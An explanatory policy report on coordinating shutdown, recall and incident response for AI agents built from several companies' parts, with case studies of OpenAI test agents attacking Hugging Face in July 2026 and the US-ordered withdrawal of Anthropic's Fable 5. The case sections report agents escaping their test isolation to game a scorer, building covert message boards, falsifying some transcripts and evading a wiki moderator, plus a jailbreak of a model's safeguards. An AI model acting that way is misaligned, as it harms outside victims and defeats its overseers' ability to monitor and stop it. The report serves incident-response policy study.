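# Coordinating Shutdown, Recall and Incident Response Across AI Systems Owned by Different Companies

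## What must be coordinated when an AI incident crosses company lines

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as code, web browsers and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks. It can place an order, change a database or send a message itself, whereas a chatbot writes a reply for someone to read. Several companies, often in different countries, may supply the agent's parts. If the agent starts to do damage, each company can halt the part it controls, but none may be able to halt the whole system. Coordinating a shutdown, recall or incident response means getting these companies and their regulators to act on the same system in time and in a workable order.

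Suppose a food wholesaler in Rotterdam uses an agent to reorder stock. A laboratory in California developed the model, which generates instructions for each next step, and runs it on its own machines. A German software firm sells the program that calls the model, keeps track of the task and carries out the instructions. That program runs on a server the wholesaler rents from a cloud company in Ireland. The agent's tools are a mail account, a bank's payment service and the ordering sites of forty suppliers. One Friday night, the agent misreads a stock file and starts ordering and paying for the same frozen fish every ten minutes.

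The wholesaler's staff notice the problem first. They can ask the bank to block payments, but they cannot inspect the model, and several suppliers have already loaded their trucks. The laboratory could refuse the program's requests, but it may not be able to tell them from any other customer's. The cloud company can switch off the server but does not know what is running on it.

Real products have the same structure as the invented wholesaler example. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, and only the frontier laboratories and Chinese developers ran their own models. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, used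 only OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers configured and started the agents. The chain is shorter for ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI makes both the model and the surrounding program. OpenAI can see how people use the agent but has limited control over what happens at the external tools.

When control of an AI system is split between companies, knowledge of its risks is split too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the result accountability fragmentation and explains why the organisation that uses the system, and that regulators expect to manage its risks, may not know what those risks are. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may also be unaware that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when two suppliers' technologies interact in use. Incidents caused by such interactions are harder to investigate, because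 the cause may not appear in any one firm's records.

### Reporting, response and the kinds of stop

Two roles recur in the law and in company documents. A provider develops and supplies an AI model or system, and a deployer uses it in its own work or service. The laboratory and the software firm are both providers, and the wholesaler is the deployer. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also defines the term "downstream provider" for a firm that, like the German software firm, builds a system around a model, whether the model is its own or another company's.

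*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting from incident response, terms people often use interchangeably. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Reporting is a formal notice to a government body after an event that meets set criteria, and the information usually travels one way. Response is the work of containing the event, limiting the harm and recovering from it, usually under time pressure and with incomplete information. The Forum warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. Its members have an interest in narrow reporting duties, but the point holds regardless, because a regulator can receive a perfect report of an incident and still have no means of stopping it.

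The Forum's account of response puts the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams in charge and treats everyone else as support, but with the wholesaler's agent it is hard to say which firm is the affected developer.

An incident can also fall well below the reporting threshold and still need someone to act. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent error that leaves a company with a few hundred surplus pallets may meet none of these criteria, but somebody still has to stop the agent.

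A stop is any measure that halts a running AI system, wholly or in part; a shutdown is a complete stop. The Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, so customers who already have the system may keep running it. Recall applies to the systems customers already have, and covers any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A provider may be able to recall a system that customers reach over the internet by cutting off access itself, but recalling a program installed on customers' own machines probably requires each customer to act.

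Everyday usage is looser than the Act's. Oren Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop*, a law article on halting AI systems in operation, that Anthropic "withdrew" two models from everyone in June 2026. Customers were already using both, so in the Act's terms this is closer to a recall.

### Where someone can halt a running agent

A model does not act on the outside world by itself. When a user asks it to send an email, the model produces a request, and a program with access to the mail account sends the message. Perez builds on this division because the program is conventional software, which people can stop by revoking its password or digital key, closing the account or cutting the connection. These measures work whatever the model writes next. He identifies six "interruption sites", points at which someone can halt a running agent.

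| Interruption site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What may go on regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Ends the output of new instructions | The program may carry out instructions it already has |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | Cuts the agent off from a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | Ends the running program | The program can start again elsewhere |
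| The model's servers | Model provider | Leaves requests to the model unanswered | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds access to computing hardware | Chips already in use keep working, since export controls govern acquisition |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Switches off the equipment | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

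Perez does not claim the list is exhaustive. He adds another site, the channel through which a group of agents passed messages to one another. It came to light in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The model provider normally controls two of the six sites, and a halt there is powerful but imprecise. Many of the agents in the Index depend on three model families, so switching off a model would also halt many agents that were working properly. It might still fail to stop the agent causing the incident, because nine of the thirty agents let users choose among models from different providers, and a deployer could switch the agent to another model and keep it running.

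Controls nearer to the deployer are more precise, where they exist. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop twenty of the thirty agents. They found none for four (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n), although these agents act without supervision. They read public documents and did not test the products, so undocumented stop functions may exist. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or retract the whole deployment.

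Services that receive an agent's requests, such as the bank in the example, can also refuse them, but often they can't tell that the requests come from an agent. Only seven of the thirty agents published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to verify them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. A supplier that receives forty identical orders may therefore be unable to tell that an agent sent them, or whom to contact about them.

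Halting the agent does not undo the messages, payments, calendar entries and record changes it has already made, and actions pending at the time of the halt may still go through. In Rotterdam, the trucks keep driving and Monday's scheduled payments stay in the bank's queue. The order of steps also matters. The first step should probably be to revoke the agent's access to the payment service, since money leaves through it. The server should be shut down only after someone has copied its logs, because shutting it down first could destroy the record of which orders went out.

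Perez examined forty laws, codes and other governance instruments and found none that provides for a halt at several sites at once. By his count, no instrument in force covers the processors, the power supply or the servers that run a deployment. Some researchers have proposed processors that work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing permission. This would make it practical to halt an agent at the chip, but someone would have to decide repeatedly whether to renew permission.

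### Four ways to coordinate independent actors

The simplest arrangement is a single commander who can give everyone else binding orders, and its advantage is speed. In March 2019, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded two Boeing 737 models by emergency order, without needing the agreement of the airlines under its authority. Perez points out, though, that a commander halting an AI agent would need a working line of communication to every site, a plan for the order of the halts and a way to verify that each had taken effect. Legal power over all six sites doesn't provide these, because the firms still operate the controls.

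In a second form of coordination, a lead actor takes the main decisions and secondary actors keep narrower powers over what they control. Cross-border insolvency law works this way, with a main proceeding where the debtor company has its centre and secondary proceedings in other countries where it does business. The hard part is agreeing who leads, because an agent has no registered office, and the model, the program and the damage may each be connected to a different country.

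Separate official proceedings about the same event or company can run in parallel without a leader, with each participant under a legal or contractual duty to cooperate by sharing information and aligning its actions with the others'. For example, when several companies in one group become insolvent in different EU states, each can have its own proceeding, but the courts and administrators must cooperate. Nobody gives up authority, which makes the arrangement easier to accept but also means it can deadlock.

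The last form is a voluntary coalition, such as the one that antivirus companies, internet domain registries and service providers formed to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in November 2008. A coalition can start work before legislators notice the problem, but any member can leave.

Voluntary coordination is roughly the default for AI agents. Perez found no instrument that obliges firms sharing a deployment to cooperate in stopping it. Public authorities have powers over particular companies or products, so an incident could easily lead some firms to cooperate voluntarily while several regulators each issue orders to the companies under their authority.

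### Five questions for any arrangement

Any arrangement has to settle who may start the response, who must obey, how fast they must act, what happens to those who refuse, and who decides on a restart. The same questions arise with insolvent companies, failing banks and defective airbags, so the answers from those fields can be compared.

**Who may start the response?** The people who first see the harm may lack both the authority and the means to halt anything. Giving more people that power carries a risk of impersonation. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone who starts a response must therefore be able to prove their authority, and the rules must specify what evidence is enough.

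**Who must obey?** One firm can easily have the legal duty to act while another has the technical control. An order to the wholesaler achieves little if the German software firm holds the payment credentials. Perez observes that even at a single site, the permissions needed for a lasting halt may be split among different parties, so that no one party can carry it out alone.

Companies must agree on how fast to shut a system down. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Stopping a system too quickly can also do harm. A chemical plant that loses power in the middle of a reaction may release the gas its operators wanted to contain. An agent that controls part of a water system could pose a similar problem, so a deadline for shutting it down has to come with a sequence of steps and some way to keep the water running.

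**What happens if a firm refuses to interrupt an agent?** The firm may have decent reasons, since halting a model's servers cuts off other customers and closing an account may breach a contract. It may also be earning money from the agent, which Perez lists among the reasons that the party able to interrupt has little incentive to do so. An authority with the right powers can fine the firm, obtain a court order or act through another site instead, while a voluntary coalition can only repeat its request.

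Perez found no instrument that names who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. This gap can cause harm when the systems have several owners. Suppose the software firm corrects the misread stock file on Saturday and restarts its program. The bank hears that the fault has been fixed and lifts its block. If nobody has cleared the payment queue, Friday's payments will then go out.

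## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On 5 July 2026 OpenAI found that AI agents taking a series of cyber tests had broken into one of its internal services. It restarted the tests on 7 July, believing it had fixed the problem. Within a week, agents in the new round had broken into Hugging Face, which cut them off without knowing whose they were.

Control was less divided here than with the wholesaler's agent. OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and managed the environment they worked in, so it controlled most of the interruption sites. The damage, however, extended beyond OpenAI. The internal service ran software from JFrog, an outside vendor. On their way to Hugging Face, the agents used an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. They also stored files in a user's account on a platform that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1".

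### Warnings inside OpenAI

The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off safeguards that its public products have. It meant to keep each agent isolated from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August 2026 that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

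The first signs came in May, when agents in training runs left notes for one another in the service that supplied their software packages. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours. On 27 June a security alert led on-call staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

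Stopping that day would have been easy, because the people who saw the problem worked for the company that could end it. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system but did not, what was lacking was mostly technical capacity. The June decision doesn't fit that pattern, because OpenAI had the authority and, as far as its report shows, the means, but the staff on duty did not think the problem was serious enough to stop.

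On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the package service down. After discovering that agents had gained administrator control of it, responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI reported the weakness to JFrog. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company then resumed work, believing it had solved the problem. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had traced it eight days before. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

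### The intrusion and two separate responses

On 8 July agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again. The best count of them is in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

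Hugging Face later inferred that the agents were trying to cheat the test and expected to find its reference solutions on the platform (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. A victim could hardly have discovered that motive from its own logs.

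noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' first recorded action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The worst of it came over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. In under 13 hours the agents went from running code on a single machine to administrator access across several groups of servers.

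Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. They also notified law enforcement; Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, citing Reuters, names the FBI. Hugging Face did not yet know which model powered the agents. It thought it could be either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

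Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models for its forensic analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives defenders fuller use of its models' cyber capabilities, only after Hugging Face had found this workaround.

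On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. But Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites Reuters and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf for the claim that the companies did not communicate until about 20 July. Perhaps a routine customer query never reached Wolf.

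Two days after that query, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity in its systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including keys to OpenAI's own security tools.

On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in the Organization 1 account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same Organization 1 account. The companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident only when they compared these details. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its models' role the next day.

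Some use of the models continued after the tests stopped. OpenAI's teams reported that the family of research models was shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. On 29 July it found another saved version from the same family still running and shut it down.

Almost everything known about who knew what inside OpenAI comes from the company itself. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, but their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes or the compromise of 19 July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Because there was so much material, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026),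 OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the start of the period, but they reviewed almost nothing from before 7 July.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for much wider access in such cases, including interviews with staff. Interviews could help explain why the 27 June run continued.

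### What each company could stop alone

| Measure | Who could take it | What it needed from another company |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the agents off from Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | Nothing |
| Ending the tests and shutting down the models | OpenAI | Nothing, once it knew there was a problem |
| Replacing stolen Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face | A list of the credentials OpenAI had found |
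| Repairing the package software for all its users | JFrog | OpenAI's report of the weaknesses |
| Tracing the intrusion to its source | Neither company alone, in practice | The other's records, for comparison |

Hugging Face could protect itself but could not shut down the agents. If it had blocked them a day earlier, the tests would still have continued, and the same agents could have tried other targets. OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any moment, but it did not know about the attack. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

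A warning from OpenAI to Hugging Face could have helped as early as May. On 26 May, agents in another OpenAI workload used six Hugging Face user credentials that their owners had left exposed online to write to the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, and in July the agents found fourteen other credentials, so a warning in May would not by itself have prevented the break-in. But Hugging Face would have known that OpenAI's agents could reach its platform, and might have called OpenAI that weekend in July. It is unclear from OpenAI's report whether anyone there noticed the May activity at the time.

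The clearest missed chance came on 17 July, when OpenAI asked about its own data, as any customer might, but apparently did not ask whether anything in the intruder's traffic pointed to OpenAI. Its report does not give the date when Hugging Face found the name of OpenAI's package service. If Hugging Face already had it that Friday, the companies could have made the connection three days sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, where the agents had been inactive since Monday. But it might have spared OpenAI the compromise of 19 July, in which agents regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left behind.

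### Whether any law required contact

No AI-specific law appears to have required either company to call the other. Perez points out that Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems, and that state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a running system. He says a private firm's own defences stopped the intrusion at Hugging Face.

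General data-breach rules, such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, can require a company to notify a regulator and the people whose data an intruder has reached. Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties "directly as required", which suggests that it recognised such duties. OpenAI, whose agents had broken in, was one of its customers. If either company had a duty to contact the other in the first days, it was probably Hugging Face, and only if the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

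An executive order of June 2026 directs the US Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But prosecution happens only after an attack, and it would probably be difficult here because OpenAI did not intend this one. Negligence law might give Hugging Face a claim for its losses, but the prospect of damages gave OpenAI no guidance on whom to call on 5 July or what to report.

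The companies cooperated anyway. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account of the incident and promised to notify the owners of other services where its agents had entered user accounts. It is also writing a new response protocol that will specify who inside the company may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration. The protocol provides for notifying outsiders "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

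### Notice to victims, and a shared contractor

Without a common rule, the speed of disclosure has varied widely. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found its link to the break-in, but Hugging Face had already published an account of the break-in and was collecting its own evidence. A victim that has noticed nothing depends entirely on the company behind the agent to tell it, and after ten weeks it may no longer have the logs needed to check what happened.

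Meta and Google each disclosed, weeks apart, intrusions that took place during tests run with the same contractor, Irregular. A contractor that tests models for several laboratories may be the first to see whether two incidents have a common cause. Its contracts determine whether it may warn its other clients, and a confidentiality clause written to protect a client's unreleased model could easily prevent this. A duty that binds only the laboratories would not solve the problem. The contractor would need its own duty, or at least permission to share what it had learned about a faulty test set-up without naming the client.

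OpenAI has acknowledged that there is no agreed standard for disclosing such behaviour (Simon, 2026, *The Crowd in the Machine*). It has since proposed its own framework, but Simon objects that one company's own framework is not a standard for all the organisations an incident involves.

### A shared procedure and an unknown source

Simon works at Microsoft Security and has spent years studying crisis informatics, or how people communicate in emergencies. One of the field's main findings is that people who lose their usual channels gather on whatever channel remains, form new groups and invent rules as they go. Simon sees the same pattern in OpenAI's agents. They were cut off from one another by design, yet they converged on an improvised channel, developed message conventions and let one agent direct the work of hundreds. Some began to sign their messages cryptographically after agents posted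 under one another's names.

His second case is a dormant German-language programming wiki. From May 2026, OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits there under more than 3,700 self-chosen names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. When a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Like Hugging Face, the moderator could clean up one site but could not halt the agents.

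Closing such a group's channel may do little to stop it. OpenAI cleared the first message board by 6 July, and agents had built another by 8 July. This is consistent with Simon's comparison of the agents to human crowds. OpenAI's explanation is more specific. It says its models learned to use improvised channels during training, and that the agents that built the July board came from a model trained while the earlier board existed. If OpenAI is right, the habit is part of the model, and stopping it for good requires acting on the model itself. Simon accepts that both explanations can be true. His study relies on published accounts, and he treats the parallel with human crowds as an interpretation of the events.

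Simon's separate argument for a shared procedure is that the organisations also failed to coordinate. He says emergency services faced a similar problem when social media multiplied the number of channels and actors in a disaster. In response, independent responders drew up a standard operating procedure by consensus. Israeli and Jordanian responders developed a joint procedure and practised together in a simulated earthquake. For AI incidents, Simon wants a common definition of what companies must report, preserved evidence, and agreed terms on which independent investigators can see it. He has also argued that large cyber-attacks on states call for a designated coordinating authority, and he would apply that structure to laboratories, cloud companies and regulators.

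There is little evidence that this would work for AI companies. In a cross-border exercise that Simon ran, a team using social media found 95.45% of the simulated casualties, against 86.36% for a team using conventional methods. Those percentages would fit 21 and 19 casualties out of 22. The exercise tested a communication tool among rescuers who wanted to cooperate, so it did not test whether rival companies would share evidence that might embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits.

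Preserved evidence from any source would have been useful in July. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, so records from a second company are a valuable check. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see.

But a procedure that begins with a call to the responsible company would have failed at once, because Hugging Face did not know whom to call and OpenAI did not know it was responsible. A coordinating authority could have connected the two if Hugging Face had reported an intrusion by unknown agents and OpenAI had reported agents breaking out of their limits in a test. That would have required OpenAI's discovery of 5 July to count as reportable before any outsider was known to have been harmed. The definition of a reportable incident therefore matters more than the rest of the procedure,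 and Simon leaves that definition to the drafting organisations.

Even without a suspect, Hugging Face could also have sent technical traces of the attack to every large AI company and asked each to search its own records. It had extracted such traces by 16 July. If they included the name of OpenAI's package service, OpenAI could have recognised it immediately, four days before it made the connection. AI companies had not yet formed their alliance and reporting scheme, so Hugging Face would have had to find the right person at each company itself. It would also have had to trust these people with details of an open investigation.

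A company that recognises the traces as its own must then be willing to say so. Its lawyers may advise silence until they know more, so the procedure would need a short deadline for replies and probably some limit on how others may use them. If a criminal group had been running an open-weight model on its own machines, every laboratory could have searched honestly and found nothing. Hugging Face would have had no way to distinguish this from a case in which the laboratory responsible had searched carelessly and missed the evidence.

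## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the AI Kill Switch Act

A month before the Hugging Face intrusion, a letter from the US government led Anthropic to shut down two AI models worldwide in one evening. Anthropic had released the models under its own name three days earlier, so nobody had to trace their owner. On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, and the Miami Herald reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had disabled both models for all users by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

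Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that checked each request and sent any that involved hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

The directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that this was not a general shutdown order, and US citizens could lawfully have kept their access. But the order took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

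### The stated danger and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity, Gizmodo reports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly defended the use of export control. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or take the model down, and Anthropic refused. He also said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable, accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and described export control as a reluctant last resort.

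Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, was less specific when a House committee questioned him in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Anthropic disputed both the facts and the threshold for a recall in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It described a narrow jailbreak that consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet build a model that resists every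 jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop all new releases by frontier companies. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process with clear and fair rules.

Anthropic later tested other models on the one working exploit in Amazon's report, and all of them could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If the tests were sound, this technique gave attackers nothing new. The tests don't show whether someone could have widened the same gap in the safeguards enough to reach the model's full hacking ability, which a government might reasonably fear three days after a release. Sacks' description implies that this was possible, but the government disclosed no specific finding to support him. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged both its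 old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That judgment is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, though the only public account of it is Anthropic's.

Some observers suspected that the order reflected a government grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models. But Perez notes that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

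### Export law as a stopping power

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, its way of privately telling one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. It regularly sends these letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, a letter this broad had no precedent.

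Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his order covered foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. Sending a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, abroad would probably count because the weights are technology, but Fable users receive only the model's replies. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

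The government would most likely point to distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on a huge number of Fable's replies to gain some of its ability without the weights. The essay responds by analogy that the rules do not treat giving a program's executable code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though programmers can, with difficulty, recover the source code from it.

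Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible for another reason. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include a reply that helps someone build an attack tool. But this reasoning would justify barring foreigners from every use of the model only if Anthropic's filters were failing to catch such replies, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

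These doubts did not slow the shutdown. Anthropic complied within hours, as most companies facing criminal penalties would, whether or not the order was lawful. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, eleven days after the models were shut down.

The directive also bypassed a framework that President Trump had created ten days earlier. Executive Order 14,409, dated 2 June, provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Section 3(c) forbids reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, and Perez concludes that the order supplied no legal basis for the letter. Kessler nonetheless told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's process, so a company would take a risk by treating the arrangement as optional.

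### One government's order and everyone else's service

Recognition means that one state accepts that another state's order has effect on its own territory. No other state had to do this in June, because the US government wrote to a company that it could punish and that controlled the model. Customers in other countries lost the service as a result.

The procedure also did not provide for consultation. Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that this one went through no interagency review. Because the procedure can leave out the State Department, it has no obvious point at which a foreign government could give its view. At least one foreign public body knew the model well, since the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release,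 but neither Anthropic nor Kessler mentioned anyone consulting the institute.

Other governments could not have reversed the result either. The European Commission has its own powers over AI models, but it could hardly have ordered Anthropic to keep serving Europeans when doing so would have exposed the company to prosecution at home. Anthropic's home state led the response because it had the most power over the company, and no international rule had given it that role.

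The order also removed the model from services that other companies sold. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that customers of Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot all lost access at once. Sessions in progress began to fail, and new requests quietly fell back to a substitute model. This fallback is convenient for ordinary tasks such as drafting a letter, but in an incident it could let a misbehaving agent continue on a different model while its owner believes it has stopped.

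Control is divided on these platforms. According to Virtualization Review (2026), Claude models on Foundry run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, while Anthropic processes the data and is responsible for the agreed level of service. A letter addressed to Anthropic therefore ended a service on Microsoft's machines. Amazon, whose researchers' report set off the withdrawal, was an investor in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and resold its models. A business partner may be the first to find a dangerous fault, but it will rarely be disinterested.

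Business customers also had to consider whether they might be in breach themselves. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. If Anthropic had kept the models running only for Americans, every firm with a product built on Fable might have had to sort its own users by nationality.

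Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services on 1 July. Customers of the resellers Amazon, Google and Microsoft had lost the model at the same moment as everyone else but waited slightly longer to get it back.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government early access to future models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how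 easily others could find it. If both sides had accepted such a scale in June, they could at least have used the same criteria to argue about the jailbreak's severity.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would give the government explicit power to order a stop. Two days earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls the breach behind the bill. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The timing is evidence against this, since the draft on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The sponsors also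 cited the events of 12 June in their press release, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

Before either event, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers using enough computing power to train such a model. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The federal bill keeps the requirement for developers, drops the one for cluster operators, and adds an official who can order a shutdown.

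H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or one that incorporates it
- it offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar
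- it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, counting affiliates.

The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, would update the definitions of covered entities and technology every year.

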